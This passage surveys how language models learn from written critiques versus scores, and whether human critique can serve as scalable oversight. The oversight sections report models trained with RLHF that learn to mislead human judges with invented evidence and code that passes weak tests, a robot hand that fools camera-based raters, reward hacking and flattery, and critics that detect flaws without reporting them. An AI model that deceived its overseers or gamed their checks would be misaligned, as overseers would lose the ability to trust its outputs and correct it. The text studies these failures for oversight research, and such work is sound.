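Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to compare such different kinds of feedback. They treat each one as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. The probability that a person picks option c is

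P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r(c) is the average reward of the behaviours that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks good ones. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. A robot can apply Bayes' rule to each choice and update its beliefs about what the person wants.

| Feedback | The options | What an option stands for |
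|---|---|---|
| Choice | The two behaviours shown | That behaviour |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have shown | That behaviour |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did (+1), or what the person had expected (−1) |
| Language | Everything the person might have said | All behaviours that fit the words |

Scores are hard to interpret, as the third row shows. People reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with their expectations, so the same behaviour can earn different scores.

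A choice between two options reveals nothing about what they have in common. In one of Jeon and colleagues' illustrations, a person chooses a path that avoids a rug over one that crosses it. The robot learns that the person dislikes it going on the rug but learns nothing about the destination, because both paths end in the same place. Similarly, if two queries return addresses, a choice between them can't reveal that the user wanted names.

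With language, the robot can also learn from what the person left out. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water," but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. The critique "Address is wrong" also suggests that the filter is fine. This inference is risky because it depends on a guess about what else the person considered saying. In SPLASH, about one critique in seven described only part of the correction.

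The formula also shows a drawback of giving people more options. Suppose again that one of 40 edits is right and has a reward of 1, while the others have a reward of 0. The table compares a person who has to name the right edit with one who only has to pick the better of two outputs. The rewards of the two outputs also differ by 1, and the outputs divide the candidate edits evenly.

| β | Names the right edit | Bits | Picks the better output | Bits |
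|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 0.2 | 88% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34% | 0.9 | 95% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 79% | 3.5 | 99% | 0.9 |

Naming the edit gives more information than choosing only if the person is reliable enough. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) analyzes a similar crossover between comparisons and demonstrations. The calculation probably underestimates critics because it assumes that all 39 wrong edits are equally tempting, when someone who wants names is unlikely to ask for a different filter by accident.

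Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot should request the kind of feedback likely to teach it the most, weighed against the burden of providing it. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustments. Critiques might follow the same pattern. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines informative feedback as feedback that adds something new, so the value of a comment depends on what the model has already learned.

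### Which part earned the score?

When a long output gets a low score, the training algorithm has to determine which parts were responsible, which is called the credit assignment problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, handles this by comparing several answers to the same request. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and many versions also divide by the standard deviation. The resulting number, called the advantage, is the same for every token in the answer. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

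Suppose a model writes four queries for the film request, all with the right filter.

| Column returned | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | +0.75 |
| Address | 0 | −0.25 |
| Address | 0 | −0.25 |
| Identifier | 0 | −0.25 |

The filter appears in all four queries, so its advantages add up to zero. The name column gets +0.75 and the address column gets −0.5. The scores are enough to locate the fault without anyone describing it, but only because the model happened to write a correct query.

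If all four queries are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This often happens with hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time.

A critique can locate the fault even when there is no successful answer to compare with. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, for example, uses a complaint to give each token its own score. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the model to predict the critique of its own answer, so that each word of the critique provides a training signal even if the answer's reward is zero.

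A critique has to fit the output it describes. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a model to judge edited images using 200,000 examples with explanations. Performance fell substantially when the researchers shuffled the explanations among the examples, so the benefit didn't come simply from adding text.

### How much faster could learning from words be?

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) set out to prove when written feedback is enough to learn from. In their model, a learner repeatedly takes an action and receives written feedback, but never sees its reward. The learner considers a set of hypotheses about what the problem is. In the film case, one might be that the user wants names and another that the user wants identifiers.

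The theory makes three main assumptions:

1. The true hypothesis is in the set, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis how much reward each action would earn.
2. The learner can tell how well a hypothesis fits the feedback it has received.
3. The feedback is unbiased, which means that on average no hypothesis fits it better than the true one.

The second assumption doesn't require the learner to know which hypothesis is true. Suppose the learner bets that a coin will land heads, and the feedback is "match". This rules out the hypothesis that the coin always lands tails, but not that it is fair. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails would rule out more.

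Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of actions in which every action is new. An action counts as new if two hypotheses can both fit the feedback on all earlier actions but differ by more than a small amount on this action's reward. The more each piece of feedback reveals about the rewards, the shorter the sequence is.

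Their main example is a problem with L steps and S possible answers at each step, where the reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table ignores constant factors.

| Feedback | Difficulty grows with | For L = 5 and S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S to the power L | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
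| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

The gap between the first two rows is the exponential advantage that Xu and colleagues describe. This advantage depends on there being several steps. With only one, as in the film query, pointing out the mistake helps no more than a score, and only the correction saves time.

The critique's advantage in this example also depends on the score being all or nothing. If the score counted the correct steps, a learner could change one step at a time, check whether the score rose, and find the answer in at most about S × L attempts. Much of the advantage therefore comes from comparing a detailed comment with a very crude score. The example also assumes that the learner has no idea which answers are plausible, whereas a language model has some idea.

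A more general result is that when feedback reveals at least as much about the rewards as the rewards themselves would, learning from words is no harder by this measure than learning from scores. Xu and colleagues classify choices and demonstrations as feedback that this result doesn't cover.

They also present an algorithm, HELiX, which works as follows:

1. It discards the hypotheses that fit the past feedback poorly.
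2. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis.

Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the learner's regret, the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. Over T steps, regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Under this limit, halving the average loss can take 16 times as many steps. Stronger assumptions about how the learner measures fit reduce this to four times as many.

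In the practical version of HELiX, a language model generates several hypotheses and scores actions under each one. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HELiX did better at Battleship and Minesweeper than a version that considered one line of reasoning at a time. Both versions received feedback in words, so the experiment supports HELiX's way of exploring but doesn't test whether feedback in words is better than scores.

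Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can overstate difficulty. If the feedback identifies the best action but gives no information about the other rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the problem is trivial. They say it is uncertain whether current models can reliably propose plausible hypotheses. The third assumption may be the hardest for real critics to meet. The theory allows for random errors and small biases, but a user who consistently asks for the wrong table would lead the learner to the wrong hypothesis.

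### Training a model to expect praise

Luo and colleagues keep the words of the feedback in training by giving them to the model as part of the prompt. Their method, the feedback-conditional policy, has two stages. In the first:

1. The base model writes eight answers to each problem. The researchers drop problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
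2. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, writes feedback on the answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model to write each answer when given the problem and its feedback.

The model learns which kinds of answers get which kinds of comments, including criticism. To get a good answer to a new problem, a user puts praise before the problem, such as a comment that the answer is correct and concise.

In the second stage, the researchers include praise in the prompt with each problem, and GPT-5-nano comments on the model's answers. The researchers then train the model on the same answers, replacing the praise with the new comments. If the praise led to a bad answer, the model learns to link that answer with criticism.

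The first stage aims for the probabilities

P(answer | problem, feedback) ∝ P(answer | problem) · P(feedback | problem, answer).

Suppose the base model answers correctly 20% of the time, and the judge praises 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 18% of all answers are correct and praised, and 8% are wrong and praised, so with praise in the prompt the model should be right 69% of the time (0.18 / 0.26).

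The researchers compared this method with two that use scores, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GPT-5-nano also supplied the scores for GRPO, so the comparison is fairly well controlled.

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| First stage with feedback in words | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
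| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Both stages with feedback in words | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Written feedback did about as well as scores. Most of these problems have definite answers, so a score captures most of what matters. The researchers also used some numerical information, balancing right and wrong answers in the first stage and using scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

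The trained model responded to the content of the comments, which can specify a style in a way that a single score can't. On one mathematics test, the model was right 68.5% of the time when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% of the time when it contained harsh criticism. A comment mentioning unnecessary code raised the share of answers containing code from 22.7% to 74.3%.

Comments that mentioned length could also disrupt training. Praise for being concise led to shorter answers, which earned more such praise, until the answers became too short and training became unstable. The researchers had to remove the comments about length.

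Feedback in the style of an ordinary user lowered accuracy in mathematics by 2.5 points compared with feedback in the style of a professional reviewer. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds, so the comparison tests the effect of casual wording, not of real users' mistakes.

### Using critiques when every attempt fails

Other methods keep the scores and use critiques to produce successes that the model wouldn't have found alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, present Critique-GRPO:

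1. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each gets a score and a critique.
2. If all the answers are wrong, the model writes a refinement of each one using its critique.
3. The algorithm adds a few refinements to the group, preferring correct ones.
4. GRPO trains the model on the answers and refinements as responses to the original problem. It gives extra weight to words in the refinements that the model would have been unlikely to write.

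Critiques can help a model solve problems when it learns nothing from scores alone. After ordinary training with scores, a Qwen2.5 model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. When it was told only that its answers to these problems were wrong, it solved 7% of them on revision. Also giving it the correct final answer made no difference. With a step-by-step critique from another model, it solved 55%.

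The researchers then compared the methods on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.2% | 63.8% |
| GRPO with corrections for bias | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Critique-GRPO, stating only that the answer is wrong | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Critique-GRPO, adding the correct final answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Critique-GRPO, with a step-by-step critique | 47.1% | 68.3% |

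The third row is a control, because a statement that an answer is wrong gives no more information than a score. With only this feedback, Critique-GRPO still gained about 2 of its 4.4 points over the better version of GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, from changes such as letting the model try again. The details in the critique added about 2.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 on Qwen3-8B.

Even these gains are uncertain. On Qwen2.5-7B, almost two-thirds of the 4.4-point gain came from solving nine more problems on one test of 40 competition problems. A separate analysis added the changes one at a time. Introducing the critiques raised the average by 0.6 points, and putting extra weight on unlikely words raised it by 3.1. The two effects are hard to separate because the extra weight applies to refinements that the critiques helped produce.

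GPT-4o wrote the critiques for the 47.1% result. Using a specialised critic with only 7 billion parameters gave a slightly better result, 48.0%. Fine-tuning on correct refinements, as in ILF, reached 35.2%, well below GRPO with scores alone.

GOLF, the method in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, pools feedback from several attempts:

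1. The model writes a group of answers, and a judge gives each one a score and a critique.
2. All the failed answers and their critiques go into a single prompt, and the model uses them to write a new group of refinements.
3. If the original group's average score is below a threshold, one successful refinement replaces a failed answer.
4. The algorithm trains the model both to answer the original request and to refine failed answers.

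Pooling attempts helps because one failed answer may contain a good idea that another lacks. On open-ended tasks such as creative writing, removing the critiques lowered performance by 18.9%, and removing the other attempts lowered it by 12.2%. In mathematics, removing the other attempts had a slightly larger effect than removing the critiques.

For open-ended tasks, the control was GRPO with scores from Qwen3-235B, the same judge that wrote GOLF's critiques. GOLF matched the control's final performance in a little under half as many training steps, making it about 2.2 times as sample-efficient by that measure. But if GOLF writes a full group of refinements at every step, it generates twice as many answers per step as the control, which would reduce its advantage per generated answer to about 1.1 times. The judge also uses additional compute to write the critiques.

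GOLF reached a higher final average score, 50.2 against 39.9 with Llama 3.1 8B and 69.3 against 67.0 with Qwen3-8B. For mathematics, its critiques drew on the correct answers, which a person using the model would not normally have.

Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns made a model better at revising its answers but hardly improved its first attempts. To fix this, they train the model to give the revised answer straight away, without the critique, and measure each revision against the average of the first attempts. If one of four first attempts is right and all four revisions are right, each revision has an advantage of 0.75, so the model can learn from it. The advantage would be zero if the revisions were compared only with each other.

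They also tested a full correction for the revisions coming from a different prompt, but it made training unstable, so leaving it out worked better. This gives some practical support to ILF, which takes a similar shortcut. Both this method and predicting the critique outperformed GRPO with scores alone on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing.

### Who wrote the critiques?

None of these training methods used human critiques. Language models wrote most of the critiques, and simple rules produced the rest. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used a rule-based program, this time to describe robot movements. It measured quantities such as the distance to an object and chose phrases about the robot's progress, the quality of its action and how it should move next. The researchers then penalised the robot for actions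 that made the description of an expert's action less likely. Their methods outperformed several that learn from scores. But someone had to program the rules for each task, and the knowledge in those rules may explain part of the gain.

Automatic critics don't need the six minutes of a person's time that was the largest item in the earlier calculation. They can comment on every failed attempt, and some can see the correct answer. A person might give up after a few comments, mention only one of several faults, or object to something that was right. But only the person knows which column they wanted, so a model has to guess. These experiments show that models can be trained with written feedback, but they don't show how well this would work with feedback written by people.

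Researchers have collected human feedback of this kind on a smaller scale. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) describes a game in which 208 people worked in pairs. One player had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes without knowing their value. The other, who could see the values, could then send chat messages with no time limit. The researchers used the messages to test a method that infers the values from what people write.

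### The case for scores and choices

A person can prefer one summary to another without knowing why. Choices require no technical vocabulary and very little writing, so more people can provide them. They are also easier to interpret, because the algorithm has a record of exactly which options the person saw. For tasks such as mathematics, a program can often provide the score at almost no cost.

Scores and choices are easy to combine as well. If each person picks the better summary 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right about 95% of the time. Critiques can't be combined by majority vote. Five people may point out five different faults in the same summary, and all five people may be right. If two critiques conflict, someone has to decide which to follow.

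It is also simple to check how well a model has learned from choices. Scheurer and colleagues only had to compare their reward model's predictions with people's choices on new examples. But checking whether a repair has followed a critique requires a further judgement. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model make that judgement on real conversations, the model agreed only weakly with people.

The greatest advantage of a score is that an algorithm can directly try to increase it, by comparing thousands of outputs and shifting the model towards the better ones. Critique-GRPO, GOLF and Song and colleagues' methods all still need a score to decide which refinements the model should learn. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes combining critiques with scores as a recent direction. In these methods, critiques help find better answers and scores select them.

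Two recent methods use human critiques to improve the reward model itself, so that people's words can be reused as cheaply as their choices. Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Rewarding only the right choice is a weak signal, because a model that guesses will be right half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds a second reward for making the same main arguments as a human critic. It measures the overlap with

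F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the model's arguments that the person also made, and R is the share of the person's arguments that the model made. If the person makes two arguments and the model makes four, including both of those, F1 is 0.67. The model gets no credit for its arguments if it chooses the wrong answer.

Most collections of choices come without critiques, so *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a second model on a limited number of human critiques to identify the points a good critique should cover, then applies it to examples that contain only a choice. It uses these points to score the reward model's critiques and as hints when all of that model's attempts fail. *EnGRICH* reports larger and more consistent gains than the earlier method.

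## Whether correction in words is scalable oversight

Chen and colleagues call ILF a weak version of scalable oversight, but they don't spell out the argument behind the label. It needs five premises:

1. People can notice errors in outputs they could not have produced.
2. They can say what is wrong.
3. The model carries out what they meant.
4. Repairs spread to new cases, so human effort grows more slowly than the model's output.
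5. All of this still holds when the model is more capable than its critic.

The first three premises describe consecutive steps, so their success rates multiply. If people noticed 80% of errors and described 80% of those correctly, and the corrector carried out 80% of the resulting critiques, it would fix only about 51% of the errors. If the fourth premise holds, a few people could supervise many outputs, which addresses the scarcity of human judgement. Only the fifth premise deals with supervisors who are weaker than the model.

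### Noticing an error

The SPLASH workers could reject a wrong query without knowing SQL, and many other errors are easier to spot than to avoid. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that puts "evolve" before "estimate" when alphabetizing a long list of words. Sorting the whole list takes some care, but anyone can confirm that those two words are in the wrong order.

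*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested people on questions they usually got wrong. The questions came from the hardest part of a Chinese school mathematics exam and from an English test for university English majors. In one condition people answered alone, and in another they answered after reading two worked answers from a Qwen2.5 model.

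| Questions and model | People alone | Model alone | People judging two model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| English, 7B model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% |
| English, 72B model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

People did much better when they judged the model's answers than when they worked alone, which is good evidence for the first premise. They also did slightly better than the model, but this lead is uncertain. The percentages are consistent with tests of 64 questions, which would give each human score a standard error of about 6 points, and the largest lead was 7 points.

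The design also made errors easier to notice. If two answers disagree, at least one must be wrong, but someone reading a single answer gets no such warning. The researchers had removed the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. An overseer is needed most on the questions a model always gets wrong, because its answers may all agree and so give no sign of an error.

People do much worse when an error is well hidden. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then looked for faults in these summaries, with the source text and no time limit, and found the planted flaw only 27% of the time.

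Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the page is there to object to. One summary in the same study described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom but didn't mention that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. The summary seems fine to anyone who hasn't read the story closely. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found a similar pattern among AI reviewers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the reviewers together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information.

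Sometimes the critic can't see the flaw. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgements of flat images. The hand learned to move into the viewers' line of sight, where it only looked as if it was grasping the object. A second camera would have helped the viewers see this, since watching more carefully would not have been enough. Tests, sources and sample data can reveal similarly hidden flaws in written outputs, provided someone knows which ones the critic needs.

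### Describing the symptom or the cause

About four in five SPLASH critiques described the whole correction, which is the best evidence that people can say what is wrong. The critiques in the ILF programming experiment were more detailed, but the researchers had already discarded the inaccurate ones. They were also expensive, since workers earned $23 per program and took an average of 27 minutes to write a critique and a repair.

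Casper and colleagues say that language conveys a lot of information per evaluation and reduces ambiguity about what people want. But they argue that it is hard to train a reward model on language, because people speak imprecisely and usage differs between cultures. "Quite good", for example, is often faint praise in Britain and warmer praise in the United States. They also consider the trade-off between how rich feedback is and how efficiently people can give it a fundamental limitation of RLHF. ILF doesn't need a reward model, but its corrector still has to interpret imprecise language.

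A critic can also be clear and still wrong about the cause. Suppose a shop has taken two orders, for $100 and $50, and has sent the larger one in two parcels. The manager asks for total sales, and a model writes:

```
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders JOIN parcels ON parcels.order_id = orders.id
```

This query lists each order once per parcel, so it counts the $100 twice and returns $250. The manager sees that the total is too high and writes, "Count each amount only once." A corrector can follow this literally by changing `SUM(orders.amount)` to `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)`, which adds each distinct amount once. The query now returns $150, and the manager is satisfied.

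Then the shop takes a third order, also for $50. The correct total is $200, but the query still returns $150 because it counts only one of the two $50 orders. The underlying fault was that the query looked up parcels at all. The manager noticed the error, described it honestly and got the repair they asked for, but the remaining error is harder to notice than the original.

Critics can reduce this risk by reporting what they know and leaving the diagnosis to the corrector. "The total should be $150" is a better critique here, because it gives the corrector a reason to find out where the extra $100 came from. But it doesn't rule out the bad repair, which also produces $150.

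Showing critics the result of their critique also helps. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a system where people write critiques of video captions, and each critique has to lead a model to the right final caption. This pushes people to mention every error and explain how to fix it. The method suits captions because the annotator can compare the new caption with the video, whereas the shop manager could compare the new total only with the sales made so far.

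### Following critiques and reusing them

Models act on critiques. CodeGen-Mono, the model in the ILF programming experiment, had ten attempts at each problem it had failed. It solved 13.8% of them with the right critique and 4.0% with a critique of a different program. Earlier experiments showed that much stronger models still fail to use some correct critiques and accept some mistaken ones. But this premise is the easiest of the five to improve, because developers can train models to use feedback and, where a right answer is known, measure whether they do.

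The evidence on reusing corrections is more mixed. Stored corrections help agents follow a user's preferences, but they helped much less with coding errors in the one system tested on both. Fine-tuning spreads the benefit of repairs more widely. CodeGen-Mono got better at new problems after training on its repaired programs.

ILF needs a separate human critique for each repair. Its developers acknowledge that this is a drawback compared with RLHF, whose reward model can be reused. Chen and colleagues add that a new model or task requires new critiques, though they think training on one dataset might also help with similar tasks.

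### Errors the critic can't see

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a flaw that many users would miss. Someone asks ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checks whether a file's full path starts with "/safedir".

A user who tests this function will probably find that it works, because it opens files in the folder and refuses files in "/home". But it would also open "/safedir_private/passwords", because that path starts with "/safedir" too. A user who doesn't know this trick wouldn't know to mention the problem in a critique, though a programmer who does could explain it in one sentence.

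ILF would not catch this error either if the tests missed it, because it collects critiques only of programs that fail their tests. Even if it collected critiques of every program, a critic who found no fault would provide nothing to train on.

A model's explanation can also hide a flaw. This happened by accident in SPLASH, where a plain-English step used the word "equals" but the query checked whether a name contained a word. More worryingly, training might teach a model to write explanations that make wrong answers look right.

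In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct.

On the story questions, people accepted 41% to 47% of wrong answers before the models were trained and 65% to 70% afterwards. The trained models sometimes invented evidence or made arguments with subtle causal errors. On the programming task, the trained models wrote less readable programs that were partly wrong but still passed the simple tests people wrote to check them.

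In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with this experiment. The training code had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

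Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people. The 2024 experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it is better evidence about the people who judged the answers. Even with the full story in front of them, they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with a convincing argument, though more time would probably have helped.

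### The safety case for ILF

ILF's developers have argued that it might be safer than RLHF, partly because people can criticise how a model works as well as what it produces. A model doing research might ask a question, take notes on the answer and then ask another question, and a person could correct it at each step. A score for the final report would leave the model to work out which steps were good.

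ILF also gives the model no reward to maximise, and trains it only to imitate particular refinements. A model trained with RLHF, by contrast, learns to raise its reward in any way it can, which could include flattering users. ILF's developers mention an extreme case in which a model might hack into a data centre to set its own reward very high.

The third reason is that ILF uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict text. Some researchers think that models trained this way are safer than models trained with reinforcement learning. ILF's developers treat this as an open question. They warn that as more text on the internet comes from AI, a predictive model might start to write what it expects a hostile AI to write.

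The ILF experiments don't test most of this case. People criticised finished summaries and programs, not the steps that produced them. ILF also still involves selection, even without a reward, because it keeps the refinement that passes the tests or seems to follow the critique best.

Suppose a model writes 100 reports, of which 60 are sound, 30 have flaws that critics can see and 10 have hidden flaws. The critics object to the 30. The corrector fixes 24 of them but only disguises the problem in the other six, for example by inventing a source after a critic says a claim needs one.

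| Reports | Sound | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| After correction | 84 | 0 | 16 |

The reports are better overall, but the number of hidden flaws has risen by 60%, and the critics would now find nothing wrong. Fine-tuning on these reports would teach the model to invent sources, even though ILF has no reward to maximise. Reinforcement learning might make this worse, since it would keep searching for ways to hide flaws from the critics, so the developers' argument still has some merit.

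The developers of ILF acknowledge that it needs scalable oversight just as RLHF does, and that without such oversight it may not be a reliable way to make models safe. They suggest that AI assistants could help people write the critiques, and that the model that selects refinements could learn to predict what people with such assistants would prefer.

### When a model helps write the critique

Saunders and colleagues tested this idea in 2022. They fine-tuned language models on human critiques of summaries, then showed people up to eight distinct model-written critiques of each summary. People could use, edit or ignore these critiques.

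| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

Using the help took people little extra time, and the share of critiques that were valid barely changed. But because people submitted more critiques, the number of invalid ones per summary also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. People still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

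Saunders and colleagues also compared how well the models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain the faults. The models seemed to detect some flaws that they didn't describe in their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An assistant with this gap could detect a problem without telling its user.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

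CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

CriticGPT also reported many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. People working with it wrote more comprehensive critiques than they did alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did. But their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered its critiques. In ILF, by contrast, the person finds the fault.

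In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. The 24% also means that reviewers found no serious problem in about three-quarters of the flagged answers. Still, CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that people had missed, mostly in answers that weren't code, although it had learned to criticise code.

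McAleese and colleagues list several limits of their study. Most of the programs were short, and they did not study bugs spread across many lines, which can be hard to locate or explain. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims, and the researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training. They also did not test whether a model trained on assisted feedback would write better code.

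### How people use the help

Both studies used models that are now old. Critic models have since improved, but an assistant is useful only if people can tell when to believe it. Recent studies have examined more closely whether they can.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker each judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It judged 60.5% of them correctly, fewer than people did without help.

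Some people saw only the web pages the fact-checker found and the passages it quoted. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the fact-checker's verdict was right, and it did no harm where the verdict was wrong. Other people also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. They were about 86% accurate when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong.

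This is a problem for model-written critiques, which usually give a verdict and argue for it. A helper might be safer if it quoted the relevant passage and left the conclusion to the person. Quoting would also help against invented evidence, because the quotations in this study were guaranteed to come from the cited pages.

With this kind of help, people and the AI did better together than either did alone. Accepting the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident, and asking several people with access to the evidence when it wasn't, gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. But in a later round, when people had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full reasoning and verdict made them less accurate.

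Experts also struggle to check an AI's judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. Some assessments contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. If one assessment in ten were wrong, about two-thirds of their objections would be mistaken. They also revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%), so their doubts about the AI had little effect on whether they revised.

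Giving people the same help can also make their judgements less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is too little to draw a conclusion from, but if a critique leads everyone to the same view, asking more people won't correct its mistakes.

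An assistant can avoid some of this by commenting on the person's critique instead of writing its own. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomised study at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, in which a model gave private feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the feedback. Such feedback can help someone make a vague complaint specific, but the reviewer still has to notice the problem first.

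### Who checks the critic?

Casper and colleagues point out that AI assistance can't solve alignment by itself, because someone has to make sure the assistant is aligned too. Wen, Lou and colleagues propose that people could judge the assistant's critiques instead of the original output. If that is also too hard, a model could criticise the critiques, and people could judge those criticisms. They argue that each level should be easier to judge than the one below, much as a manager can assess a report without redoing the work.

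The first test used people in every role, on five sets of questions. People who judged two critiques were on average 16 percentage points more accurate than people who answered the questions themselves. But they were only about 4.5 points more accurate than a majority vote among five answers, which takes about the same total effort.

The results were less consistent when a model wrote the answers and critiques. People's accuracy rose in three of four tests when they judged critiques instead of answers, but fell in three of four when they moved up another level. The changes and the test sets were both small, so the experiment doesn't establish that extra levels help.

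Using several different models as critics may be more promising. In Litvak's test, the best model found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the models together found 93, because some caught errors that others missed. Litvak didn't count false alarms, though, and combining the models' reviews would combine them too.

### Principles instead of critiques

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a model instead of people to write the individual critiques. People write a list of principles, such as that an answer should not help someone commit a crime. A model writes an answer, criticises it according to one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. This first stage is similar to a round of ILF with a model as the critic. In the second stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better answer in each pair,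 and the developers train a reward model on these choices.

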